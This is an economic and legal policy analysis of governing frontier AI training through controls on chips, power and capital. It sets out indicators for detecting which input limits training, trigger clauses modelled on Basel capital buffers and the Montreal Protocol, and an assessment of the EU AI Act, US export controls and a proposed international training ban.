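The gain is time. Treasury's rules on American investment in China took 16 months from President Biden's order to the start of enforcement, even though the president already had the legal authority. A new statute usually takes longer. Take a three-year period in which capital binds from the first day. A chip-only regime scores 20 throughout. If officials can start using a prepared power after one year, and the score then rises to 60, the average is:

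*(20 × 1 + 60 × 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 47*

That is slightly better than the spread regime, which pays for all three levers the whole time. But officials may never use that authority, just as the IAEA never used its right to special inspections before 1991. If the chance that they act is only even, the average score falls to 33. With a score of 75 when chips limit training, the design would still beat both pure regimes as long as the probability that chips are the limit is between about 28% and 73%.

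Vague reserve powers can also do harm. According to Morrison Foerster, while the AI Diffusion Rule was formally in place but unenforced, companies couldn't tell whether the parts that restated older guidance still applied. A law whose duties explicitly apply only after an official activates them would avoid this problem, though investors might still worry about when that would happen.

An office within BIS has broad power to restrict technology from foreign adversaries in American supply chains, and it is currently working on connected cars. Kessler expects that work to become routine and says the agency will then consider rules for other sectors. The office could perhaps extend its rules to Chinese equipment in data centres. But this power would do little to limit an American developer that uses American chips, so a government that wants to do so can't assume its existing powers are enough.

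### Matching the design to the aim

The United States should concentrate on chips if its main aim is to slow Chinese developers. Chips are the resource most likely to limit those developers, and the US government has few other ways to influence them. An extra investigator would probably achieve more by tracing smuggled or rented chips than by looking for the remaining American investors in Chinese companies.

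A government could get its own developers to accept safety tests by making the tests a condition of buying chips. It could also require reporting on power and computing contracts. Energy and financial regulators would have to do little under this approach.

Spreading the effort makes most sense when the aim is to limit the size of domestic training runs, at least from 2028, when chips may no longer be the tightest constraint. A government that can't yet pay to operate controls on chips, power and capital together could operate the chip controls and keep the other two ready in reserve. It should do so only if some official has both the authority and a reason to use the reserve controls, because otherwise it would be paying for extra administration while still controlling only chips.

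A country such as Malaysia has less choice. It hosts large data centres but doesn't control the supply of advanced chips, so its strongest powers are over land and electricity. It could still learn a lot about the chips in its data centres by requiring operators to declare them as a condition of their permits.

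## Detecting that the limiting input has changed

Reserve powers over electricity or finance help only if officials notice when chips stop limiting training. Nobody reliably announces the change, so officials have to infer it from prices, delays and unused equipment.

### What scarcity looks like

The binding input is the one for which developers would pay the most for an extra unit, relative to its normal cost. Economists call the value of that extra unit the input's shadow price. Suppose a developer has 100 megawatts of powered buildings and 50,000 H100s, which need 70 megawatts. Another 1,000 chips would enlarge its training run by 2%, while another megawatt would be worth nothing to it. If it had 80,000 chips instead, it could power only about 71,000 of them, and would pay well for another megawatt to run some of the other 9,000.

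Outsiders can't see shadow prices, but they can look for signs of a shortage. Where sellers are free to raise prices, a shortage makes the input more expensive. A utility with regulated fees can't freely raise them, so its customers wait instead. TSMC also partly rations its output. According to CNAS, it keeps capacity for reliable customers such as Apple even when others would pay more.

The most useful sign that the limiting input has changed is an idle stock of another input, which shows what is missing. Unused chips in a warehouse suggest a shortage of power or buildings, and an empty data hall with a working grid connection suggests a shortage of chips.

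### Chip rents, memory and wafers

The price of renting an H100 is the best-known indicator, but officials need other evidence to identify the limiting input. The customer is renting a chip that somebody has already installed, powered and financed, so a shortage of chips, power or capital can raise the price.

Measures of the rent also disagree. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53, or 29% above the transaction price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that companies renting out chips on demand rarely change their prices, so when demand rises they run out of chips before they raise prices. Most rentals by value are under longer contracts, which the two sides negotiate privately. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and finds that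 one-year contracts are the most sensitive to a shortage.

The price history accompanying SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows how much the choice of measure matters. The one-year figures below are the middle of the range.

| Month | One-year H100 contract, per hour | On demand, per hour | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
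| December 2025 | $1.73 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.81 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| February 2026 | $2.08 | Sold out | $2.83 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | Sold out | $2.80 |

The one-year price rose 38%, while the composite, an hourly average that gives the big cloud companies extra weight, stayed within four cents. An official who watched only the composite would have missed the shortage.

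Data on memory and wafers are evidence only about chips. SemiAnalysis projected roughly fourfold and fivefold annual increases in contract prices for two common kinds of memory in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. Part of that increase came from newer chips carrying more memory, so the price per gigabyte is a better sign of scarcity.

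Industry-wide averages can hide a shortage on one production line. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full by the end of 2025, yet advanced logic looked plentiful that year because Epoch AI's estimate of the four leading chip designers' share of production was small. That estimate covers several generations of factory.

### Chips without electricity

Nobody publishes a monthly measure of how scarce power is for AI. Connection queues and delivery times for turbines and transformers vary by place, and the public figures are often old. National electricity output is a poor substitute because it doesn't show whether power can reach data centres. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to get it to them.

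Chips that sit idle for lack of power are better evidence. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon was allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks a month although some sites had no electricity for them. *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) values the idle servers at $5 billion. At $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, they would draw about 170 megawatts, more than the largest training runs of 2025 used. But $5 billion is only about half a percent of what companies are spending on AI chips and data centres this year, so the idle servers are weak evidence of a general power shortage.

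A Wallstreetcn article summarising an October column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant gives a larger figure of nearly $350 billion for AI companies' assets that are not yet in service. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it equals about four months of spending at this year's rate and large data centres take at least a year to build. Officials should watch whether the total grows faster than spending. The article also says that the big cloud companies usually buy servers only months before a site opens, so a growing stock of servers suggests that sites are opening late.

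### What lenders charge

Capital expenditure above operating cash flow doesn't show that money is scarce, since investors may be glad to cover the difference.

Guaranteed debt can stay cheap even when lenders distrust AI developers, because the lenders are relying on the guarantor. The extra interest on loans that no large company guarantees is more informative. It was 2.75 percentage points in Anthropic's building programme. In September 2026, Wallstreetcn reported that a CoreWeave data centre bond had a 9.25% coupon, 2.7 points above similar bonds.

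New guarantees are worth counting because a slowdown in them could give warning of a capital shortage before companies cut their spending. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* warns that under current lending practice, projects will stop getting loans once the big cloud companies can't guarantee any more. One current guarantee is the $105 billion Nvidia is putting up to back OpenAI's lease payments to SB Energy, a data centre developer.

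Cancelled leases are harder to interpret because they can result from delays in getting power as well as from a lack of money. Under its $44.6 billion contract with the London start-up Nscale, for example, Anthropic can leave without penalty if Nscale delivers late, which might happen because of a late grid connection.

### Which indicators move early

The table gives the latest available values. Some are old because no newer figure is public.

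| Indicator | How often it appears | Latest value | When it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' investment | Quarterly, two to five weeks after the quarter | $136 billion planned in Asia for 2026, up 25% | Years ahead |
| Memory contract prices | At least quarterly | About four to five times the year-earlier level, early 2026 | Months ahead |
| TSMC's 3-nanometre utilisation | Irregularly, sometimes months late | Near or above 100% | Months ahead |
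| One-year H100 rent | Monthly | $2.10–2.70, April 2026 | With the shortage |
| B300 and GB300 contract rents | Monthly | Down 10% in November 2026 | With the shortage |
| Gas turbine deliveries | Irregularly | About five years for orders placed in early 2025 | Years ahead |
| Wait for a grid connection | Irregularly | Up to seven years in Virginia | Years ahead |
| Chips without power | Press reports | $5 billion at Amazon, October 2026 | With the shortage |
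| Capex against operating cash flow | Quarterly, two to five weeks late | Epoch AI projected that capex would pass cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 | Before a capital shortage, if one comes |
| Extra interest on unguaranteed debt | With each deal | About 2.7 points | With the shortage |

Suppliers' investment plans give the longest warning. The accounts of TSMC and the memory makers showed low investment in 2023 and 2024, well before chips ran short. The increase planned for 2026, which CNAS cites from TrendForce, should ease the shortage mostly between 2028 and 2030, when the new factories open. Orders give a shorter warning. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers use logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package the chip about eight weeks before, so a change in orders for those steps reaches data centres a few months later.

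Prices for future chip rentals may also help. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes an index from the data company Silicon Data that shows some businesses paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later. These prices reflect buyers' expectations, which can be wrong.

### Testing the indicators on the 2026 chip shortage

The shift from power to chips as the limiting input between late 2025 and early 2026 offers a test case for detection. Both when each sign occurred and when outsiders could see it matter.

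| When | What happened | Who could see it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | Some memory prices rose more than 600% | Anyone |
| October 2025 | One-year H100 rents stopped falling | SemiAnalysis' clients |
| November 2025 | TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand was about three times what it could make | Anyone |
| Late 2025 | TSMC's 3-nanometre lines filled up | Mainly TSMC and its customers, until SemiAnalysis wrote about it in March |
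| Mid-January 2026 | The Information reported that TSMC had refused Nvidia and Broadcom more capacity | Its subscribers, and readers of other coverage |
| Late January 2026 | One-year rents passed $2 | SemiAnalysis' clients |
| February 2026 | On-demand chips sold out, and Sam Altman named chips as OpenAI's bottleneck | Anyone |

Memory prices moved first, wafers next and rents last. On 10 December 2025, *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) still attributed a 64% fall in H100 rents to supply catching up with demand. Much of that fall had happened by October, when one-year rents levelled off.

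Rental prices for the newest chips gave no earlier warning. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor, renting a B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more than an H200 in November 2025, because supply had flooded the market. The gap didn't widen again until February. Tunguz sees short-term prices as a guide to future contract prices, but this time H100 contract prices moved at least as early.

A careful observer could have suspected a chip shortage by the end of November 2025 from memory prices and Wei's remarks, although chip rental prices still pointed to ample supply. By the end of January, three months before CNAS published its report, that observer could have been fairly confident. It was harder to tell whether power had stopped being a constraint, because Microsoft was still complaining about energy in late 2025 and nobody published a count of buildings that had power but no chips.

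This is only one test, and it's easy to pick good indicators after the event. The same indicators might have given several false alarms in other years.

### Signals that mislead

Buyers who fear a shortage may order more than they need. Suppose ten developers each need 100,000 chips, and each orders the full amount from each of two suppliers, planning to cancel whichever is slower. The suppliers receive orders for two million chips, but the developers will take only one million. If the suppliers expand to match the orders, half the chips will have no buyer. This happened to chipmakers after the pandemic, and Wei's threefold figure could include some duplicate orders.

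Officials can correct for this by counting only chip orders that have a non-refundable deposit and a powered site. But even firm commitments can exceed what buyers need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some AI start-ups are quietly trying to pass on to others capacity they had agreed to rent.

Announced data centres exaggerate demand in a similar way. Half of the large projects announced in 2026 had not started construction by October, according to Currence, a research firm cited in the Wallstreetcn article. SB Energy had contracts for 8.8 gigawatts, mostly for OpenAI, but was building only a small part of that and had no data centre running. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) calls announced demand a poor guide to lasting investment. A regulator should count sites under construction and give announcements little weight.

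Two companies can also face different limits at the same time. Around the start of 2026, Microsoft was short of power while OpenAI was short of chips, so an average across the two would not have described either company. For a rule on frontier training, officials should check what each of the few developers with the largest runs is short of.

A chip shortage can look like a capital shortage. In January 2026, server makers raised prices by more than their memory costs had risen, and SemiAnalysis found that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects because expected returns had fallen. These companies faced a financial limit, but more expensive components had caused it.

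Executives often have reasons to name a particular shortage. In February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues would quadruple if the companies had twice the computing power. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits if investors believe this. Nvidia also warns in its latest accounts that a lack of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results. That warning is stronger evidence, because the company gains nothing by frightening its shareholders.

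Regulation can also affect prices. Parekh suggests that the November 2026 rule on rented chips may free capacity for American developers by shutting out Chinese customers. If rents fall as a result, officials shouldn't conclude that chip factories have caught up with demand.

### A rule for combining the signals

Officials could ask three questions about each input every month.

| Question | Chips | Power | Capital |
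|---|---|---|---|
| Has the cost of getting more quickly risen by at least 15% in three months? | Memory prices and one-year rents | Cost of on-site generation | Extra interest on unguaranteed debt |
| Are buyers waiting longer, or are sellers turning them away? | Orders TSMC refuses, rentals sold out | Connection queues and turbine deliveries | Loans that lenders refuse without a guarantee |
| Are other inputs idle for lack of it? | Powered buildings without chips | Chips without power | Powered sites and unsold chips that developers can't afford |

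Two positive answers would put an input on watch. If they persisted for three months and came from at least two unrelated sources, officials would treat the input as limiting. Rising chip rents should count as evidence that chips are the limit only when few chips are sitting unused for lack of power. If two inputs meet the test, different developers probably face different limits.

During the earlier shift, this rule would have put chips on watch in November 2025 and confirmed the shortage at the end of January. The 15% threshold and three-month wait are judgements made with that outcome in mind, so officials should test them against the next shift before relying on them.

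As of early December 2026, the evidence on whether chips still limit training is mixed. 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026) reports that in November many rental contracts for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips got cheaper for the first time. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Chips are therefore less likely to be the limiting input than they were in spring, although in April TSMC still expected its shortage to last until 2027.

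Power is worth watching as a possible limit because Amazon has idle servers and the waits for grid connections and turbines are long. But a general power shortage should raise rents for all chips already running, and many rents are falling. Capital may also be the limit. Bryant reports higher borrowing costs and more cautious lenders, which could explain why some servers have no buyers, though weaker demand could also explain it.

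Elon Musk offers one way to reconcile this evidence. According to 金融界, he says rents are falling only for clusters of up to about 5,000 chips without fast connections, while large, fast clusters are still getting much more expensive. If so, the November fall is weak evidence about frontier training. However, Musk's company SpaceX rents out large clusters, and Parekh reports that it has cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11. A regulator could check Musk's claim by requiring cloud companies to report what they charge for clusters of more than 10,000 chips.

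## Writing rules that change when the limiting input changes

Officials who conclude that chips no longer limit training still need the legal power to respond. A legislature can give them that power in advance by writing a trigger, which changes a rule when an indicator crosses a stated value. Officials then only have to confirm that the indicator has crossed that value, because the new duties are already in the law.

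### What a trigger has to settle

Suppose a legislature wants data centres to report more often when power becomes scarce. The drafters have six choices to make.

| Choice | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Median wait for a large grid connection | It rises for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Trigger value | More than 24 months | Officials set it so high that it never applies |
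| Holding time | Two quarters | The shortage ends before the rule changes |
| What changes | Large sites report every quarter instead of every year | The new duty costs more than the information is worth |
| Who confirms it | The energy regulator, within 30 days | The regulator puts off the decision |
| Reversal | The wait falls below 18 months | The duty outlasts the shortage |

The trigger and reversal values should differ so that the rule doesn't keep switching when an indicator fluctuates around a single value. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The table shows the same effect on the reporting rule, leaving out the holding time.

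| Quarter | Wait in months | Duty with one value (24) | Duty with two values (on above 24, off below 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | Off | Off |
| 2 | 25 | On | On |
| 3 | 23 | Off | On |
| 4 | 26 | On | On |
| 5 | 23 | Off | On |
| 6 | 25 | On | On |
| 7 | 21 | Off | On |
| 8 | 17 | Off | Off |

Using two values instead of one reduces the number of times the duty changes in two years from six to two, but the duty lasts a quarter longer after the wait has clearly started to fall.

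A holding time also prevents switching, but it can miss a real shortage. In this example, if the wait had to exceed 24 months for two quarters in a row, the duty would never start, even though the wait averaged 24.4 months from the second quarter to the sixth. A two-quarter average would solve this, because it first passes 24 months in the fourth quarter.

### The Basel buffer

Banking regulators already have a rule that responds to an indicator. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets common standards for bank supervisors, created the countercyclical capital buffer. Regulators make banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, when lending grows too fast. They drop the extra requirement in a crisis so that banks can take losses and keep lending.

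The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how to calculate a suggested buffer. A regulator divides the credit owed by households and companies by the country's GDP. It then subtracts the ratio's long-term trend to get the credit-to-GDP gap. If the gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points:

*suggested buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8*

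The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 points and stays at 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap is above 10. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, adjusted for how risky they are. At a gap of 6 points, a bank with $100 billion of such assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital. Because the requirement rises gradually, a small change in the gap never causes a large change in the buffer.

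The Committee chose this indicator after comparing it with several others. Property and share prices tended to fall back towards their trends long before a crisis, so a rule using them would have released the buffer too early. Bank profits were a good warning sign in the United States and Britain before 2008 but a poor one in most other cases. The Committee also chose a broad measure of credit that includes bonds and foreign loans, so that moving lending out of the banks wouldn't lower the indicator.

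Regulators can depart from the formula, an approach the ECB (2019) calls "guided discretion", and sometimes they need to. Suppose credit equals 150% of GDP, exactly on trend, and GDP then falls by 5%. The ratio rises to about 158% although nobody has borrowed more. If the trend hardly moves, the formula gives a buffer of about 1.8% during a recession, when banks should be free to lend.

The Basel Committee recommends that regulators review the buffer at least every quarter. Regulators announce increases up to 12 months ahead so that banks have time to raise capital, but cuts take effect immediately.

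### How the buffer performed

Only 17 of the about 85 jurisdictions that had introduced the rule had a buffer above zero to release when the COVID-19 pandemic began, according to the International Monetary Fund paper *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025).

The indicator was part of the problem. The lending boom before 2008 had raised the long-term trend, so the gap stayed negative for years afterwards. Regulators could have ignored the gap, but many felt unable to act while it was deeply negative. Banks and politicians also tend to oppose higher requirements, and regulators had to show that credit growth was excessive before they could impose one.

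In 2014, *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defended the indicator as a robust single sign of growing financial risk, based on past data from many countries and crises. But the pandemic wasn't caused by a lending boom, so even a perfect measure of lending would have given no warning of it.

Releasing the buffer seems to have worked in places that had one. Miettinen and Nier cite studies from Hong Kong, the euro area and Britain in which releases supported lending, especially by banks with little capital to spare. Governments were also guaranteeing loans and central banks were easing monetary policy, so it is hard to say how much the releases contributed.

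Regulators have since started to require some buffer in normal times. By November 2024, at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted this approach or were doing so, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). Their normal rates range from 0.5% to 2%. Hong Kong had to change its law first, because the old version allowed a buffer only when credit growth was excessive.

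An AI rule could fail if officials have to prove a power shortage before data centres report anything. It would be safer to require a basic report all the time and ask for more only once officials have proved a shortage.

### Adjusting an international treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how countries can update an agreement without renegotiating it. Its members can adjust a listed chemical's harm rating and the schedule for cutting it. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

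Under the *Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment starts from a scientific assessment. Members receive proposals at least six months before the meeting that considers them. They try to reach consensus, but can decide by a two-thirds vote if that fails. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, also requires separate majorities among developing countries and the remaining members. Once adopted, an adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members are notified.

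Members have used the procedure repeatedly since 1990. In 1995, for example, they lowered the ozone-depletion rating of the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. Other changes they adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). With the six months' notice before the meeting, the process took at least 14 months.

An AI treaty could use this procedure to lower a compute threshold every year or two as training methods improve. The procedure would be too slow if the shortage shifted from chips to power within months. The voting rule would also be hard to copy, because the United States and China would probably each want a veto.

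### Revision powers in AI law

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by a delegated act. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, then has three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three. *Article 51* requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no deadline.

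The Commission has been slow to use this power, and the threshold is still 10²⁵. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

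California's technology department must recommend any updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Only the legislature can adopt them, by passing a new law. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

American export officials can act much faster. President Trump announced the looser policy on Nvidia's H200 on 8 December 2025, and it took effect on 15 January 2026 (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that the law exempts export rules from the usual requirements for public comment and a delay before they take effect.

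The latest chip shortage gives a rough standard for judging these delays. An observer could have been fairly confident that there was a shortage by the end of January 2026, and rents for some of Nvidia's newest chips started falling about ten months later, in November.

| Procedure | Time needed | Fast enough for a ten-month shortage? |
|---|---|---|
| American chip export rule | 38 days from announcement to effect | Yes |
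| EU delegated act | At least 16 months of discussion so far, then three to six months for objections | No |
| California's yearly review | 12 to 24 months from a shift to a new law | No |
| Montreal adjustment | About 14 months | No |

California's delay is longest if the shift comes just after a yearly report. The EU's legal procedure would be quick enough once started, but the Commission has no deadline for starting it.

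*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an expert panel that would revise compute limits whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. The paper cites the Commission's power as an example of letting regulators move quickly, but the Commission's record so far suggests that regulators also need a deadline.

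California and the EU can redefine which models or developers their AI rules cover, and the American agency can change what exporters may sell. None of these three powers would let officials move a duty from chips to electricity. A government that wants duties to shift to whichever input is scarce would have to write that into a new law.

### A worked clause

The clause below is for a country where chip sellers already report large sales quarterly and data centres of at least 50 megawatts report annually.

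1. Every quarter, the agency publishes three chip indicators: the one-year rent for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, the price of high-bandwidth memory per gigabyte, and the delivery time for new AI chips. It also publishes two power indicators: the median wait for a grid connection of at least 50 megawatts, and the share of the past year's chips that have no power.
2. A chip indicator eases if it falls by at least 5% from the previous quarter. A power indicator tightens if it rises by at least 5%.
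3. If the same two chip indicators ease and both power indicators tighten for two quarters in a row, quarterly reporting moves to sites of at least 50 megawatts. Their operators report their chips, all the power they use and their largest customers. Chip sellers then report once a year.
4. The agency warns operators after the first quarter. It publishes the second quarter's figures within 30 days and has another 30 days to reject the change, giving its reasons in public. Otherwise the change takes effect.
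5. Quarterly reporting returns to chip sellers once both power indicators have stayed at least 20% below their trigger values for two quarters.
6. The change expires after two years unless the agency renews it using current figures.

The figures below are invented to show how the test works.

| Indicator | Starting quarter | Next quarter | Quarter after that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour | $2.40 | $2.25 | $2.10 | Eases twice |
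| Memory price (start = 100) | 100 | 97 | 98 | Does not ease |
| Chip delivery time | 40 weeks | 36 weeks | 32 weeks | Eases twice |
| Wait for a connection | 30 months | 32 months | 34 months | Tightens twice |
| Chips without power | 2% | 3% | 4% | Tightens twice |

Two chip indicators and both power indicators meet the test, so reporting moves to the large sites. If the wait later fell to 30 months, reporting would stay there, because the condition for reversal requires a wait of about 27 months or less.

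The whole process takes about eight months from the start of the first qualifying quarter. A shortage as brief as the latest one could be nearly over by then. Monthly figures and a four-month test would save about two months but cause more false alarms. The November 2026 fall in rents wouldn't be enough to trigger the clause. Even if the last quarter of 2026 and the first of 2027 both met the test, reporting wouldn't move until the end of May 2027.

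If a clause only changes who must report, a mistaken finding that the limiting input has changed would do little harm. Site operators would file three extra reports a year, and chip sellers would report less often. If the clause imposed a cap on power, the same mistake could delay projects worth billions of dollars, so a government should require stronger evidence and an explicit decision by a senior official before the cap takes effect.

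The clause would keep chip sellers on yearly reports even if chips became scarce again while power stayed scarce. The agency should therefore be able to require quarterly reports on both inputs for up to a year.

### Objections to changing rules this way

Companies could try to manipulate the indicators. A chip seller could quote shorter delivery times, or a developer could leave unpowered chips with a supplier so that they didn't count as delivered. The agency can make this harder by using invoices and signed contracts instead of quoted figures, and by penalising false reports. Requiring several indicators also helps, because a company would have to influence more than one of them. Companies would rarely find it worthwhile to manipulate indicators to avoid a reporting duty, since filing the reports costs much less than moving a market price, but a cap on power would give them a much stronger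 reason to try.

A trigger also makes the law less predictable. The European Commission faced this objection in 2025, when it proposed that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, should start once technical standards were ready. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

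Fixed dates haven't given companies much certainty either. Many of the high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them, took effect only six days before that date. Under the worked clause, companies would know both sets of duties from the start and see the indicators every quarter, so they would be unsure only about the timing.

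Under the worked clause, the legislature approves both sets of duties in advance, and the agency decides only whether the conditions for switching exist. Some people will still object that officials, not elected legislators, would be changing the law, but the agency would have much less discretion than American export officials have. As a further check, the EU lets Parliament or the Council block a delegated act. Congress can't copy that check exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law and sending it to the president. Congress could instead alter the last point of the worked clause so that the change expires after two years unless Congress, rather than the agency, renews it.

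Stopping a government from ignoring its own rule is harder. Bank regulators had a formula they were free to depart from, and most still left the buffer at zero. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's postponement mainly gave Brussels more time. The worked clause makes inaction less likely because the change takes effect unless the agency publicly rejects it, and a company or campaign group might be able to challenge weak reasons in court. But a legislature can always repeal the clause, and an understaffed agency may never publish the indicators. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's unit for evaluating AI models had only 36 people in July 2026. If an agency of that size also had to collect data on chip rents and grid waiting times, the law should require companies to submit the figures in a standard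 form and let an outside statistics office publish them.

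## Testing existing and proposed regimes against three futures

The AI laws described so far have no trigger like the one in the worked clause. They will apply in roughly their present form whether chips, power or capital runs short, so this section examines how well they would work in each case.

### Three shortages and four questions

The odds given earlier make none of these futures unlikely enough to ignore.

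| Scarce input to about 2030 | What developers and suppliers probably do |
|---|---|
| Chips | Developers pay more, run chips for longer and look for better methods |
| Power | Developers store chips they can't run, spread training over more sites and build wherever they find electricity |
| Capital | Developers grow more slowly, and suppliers sell or rent surplus chips cheaply |

A designer can put the same four questions to a regime in each future:

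1. Does it still reach the developers that matter for its purpose?
2. Does its lever still change what they do?
3. Can officials still see what they are doing?
4. Can somebody repair the regime in time if one of the answers is no?

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions revise decisions about AI, gives some practical conditions for doing so. People need a way to record evidence and get it to an authority that has the power to act and must give reasons for its response. An advisory panel isn't enough if its findings never reach whoever controls the contracts. Revisions that respond to a shortage also have to be quick, since the latest shortage may have lasted only about ten months.

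### A proposed ban on large training runs

The test covers the EU AI Act, American chip export controls, American duties on frontier developers, and a much stricter proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty, which would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until developers could build such systems safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

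| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are very low. A developer could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days with about 290 H100s and 0.4 megawatts, for roughly $1.4 million. DeepSeek used three times as much compute to train V3.

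Countries would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many.

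Inspectors would monitor chip use with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would let companies run existing models but make large-scale training impractical. If inspectors couldn't verify how a site was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off.

The technical body would track new chips from memory and logic factories to the data centre. A factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need American and Chinese consent, because a country could keep using a factory for years after leaving the agreement.

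The agreement would also restrict research into better general training methods, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that officials could conceivably monitor them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a secret project might need only a few of them.

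### How the four regimes do

The ratings below are rough judgements. The ratings for the agreement assume that the United States and China have signed it and are carrying it out.

| Regime | Scarce input | Reaches the developers that matter | Changes what they do | Lets officials see them | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any of the three | Mostly | Yes, if they sell in Europe | Partly | Slow |
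| American chip export controls | Chips | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Fast |
| American chip export controls | Power or capital | Mostly | Less | Partly | Fast |
| American state and proposed federal duties | Chips or power | Mostly | A little | Partly | Slow |
| American state and proposed federal duties | Capital | Partly | A little | Partly | Slow |
| International agreement | Chips or power | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Fast, if Washington and Beijing agree |
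| International agreement | Capital | Yes | Yes | Partly | Fast, if Washington and Beijing agree |

The EU's ratings are the same in all three futures because the Act counts operations and the EU enforces it by controlling access to European customers. A shortage of chips, power or capital hardly affects either. The Act's weaknesses are a small enforcement unit and a threshold that the Commission has been slow to revise.

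Export controls target Chinese developers, who will probably lack chips in all three futures. But if American companies ran short of power or money rather than chips, exporters could more easily give the certification that H200 sales require and legally export more chips.

Officials can repair these controls quickly once they decide to, but they took much longer to decide on the rule for rented chips. The Commerce Department announced that rule on 16 November and put it into effect three days later, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were by then already renting the equivalent of about a million H100s.

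Congress is slower. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were moving to put the three chip bills into the defence bill, but the bills were still not law in early December.

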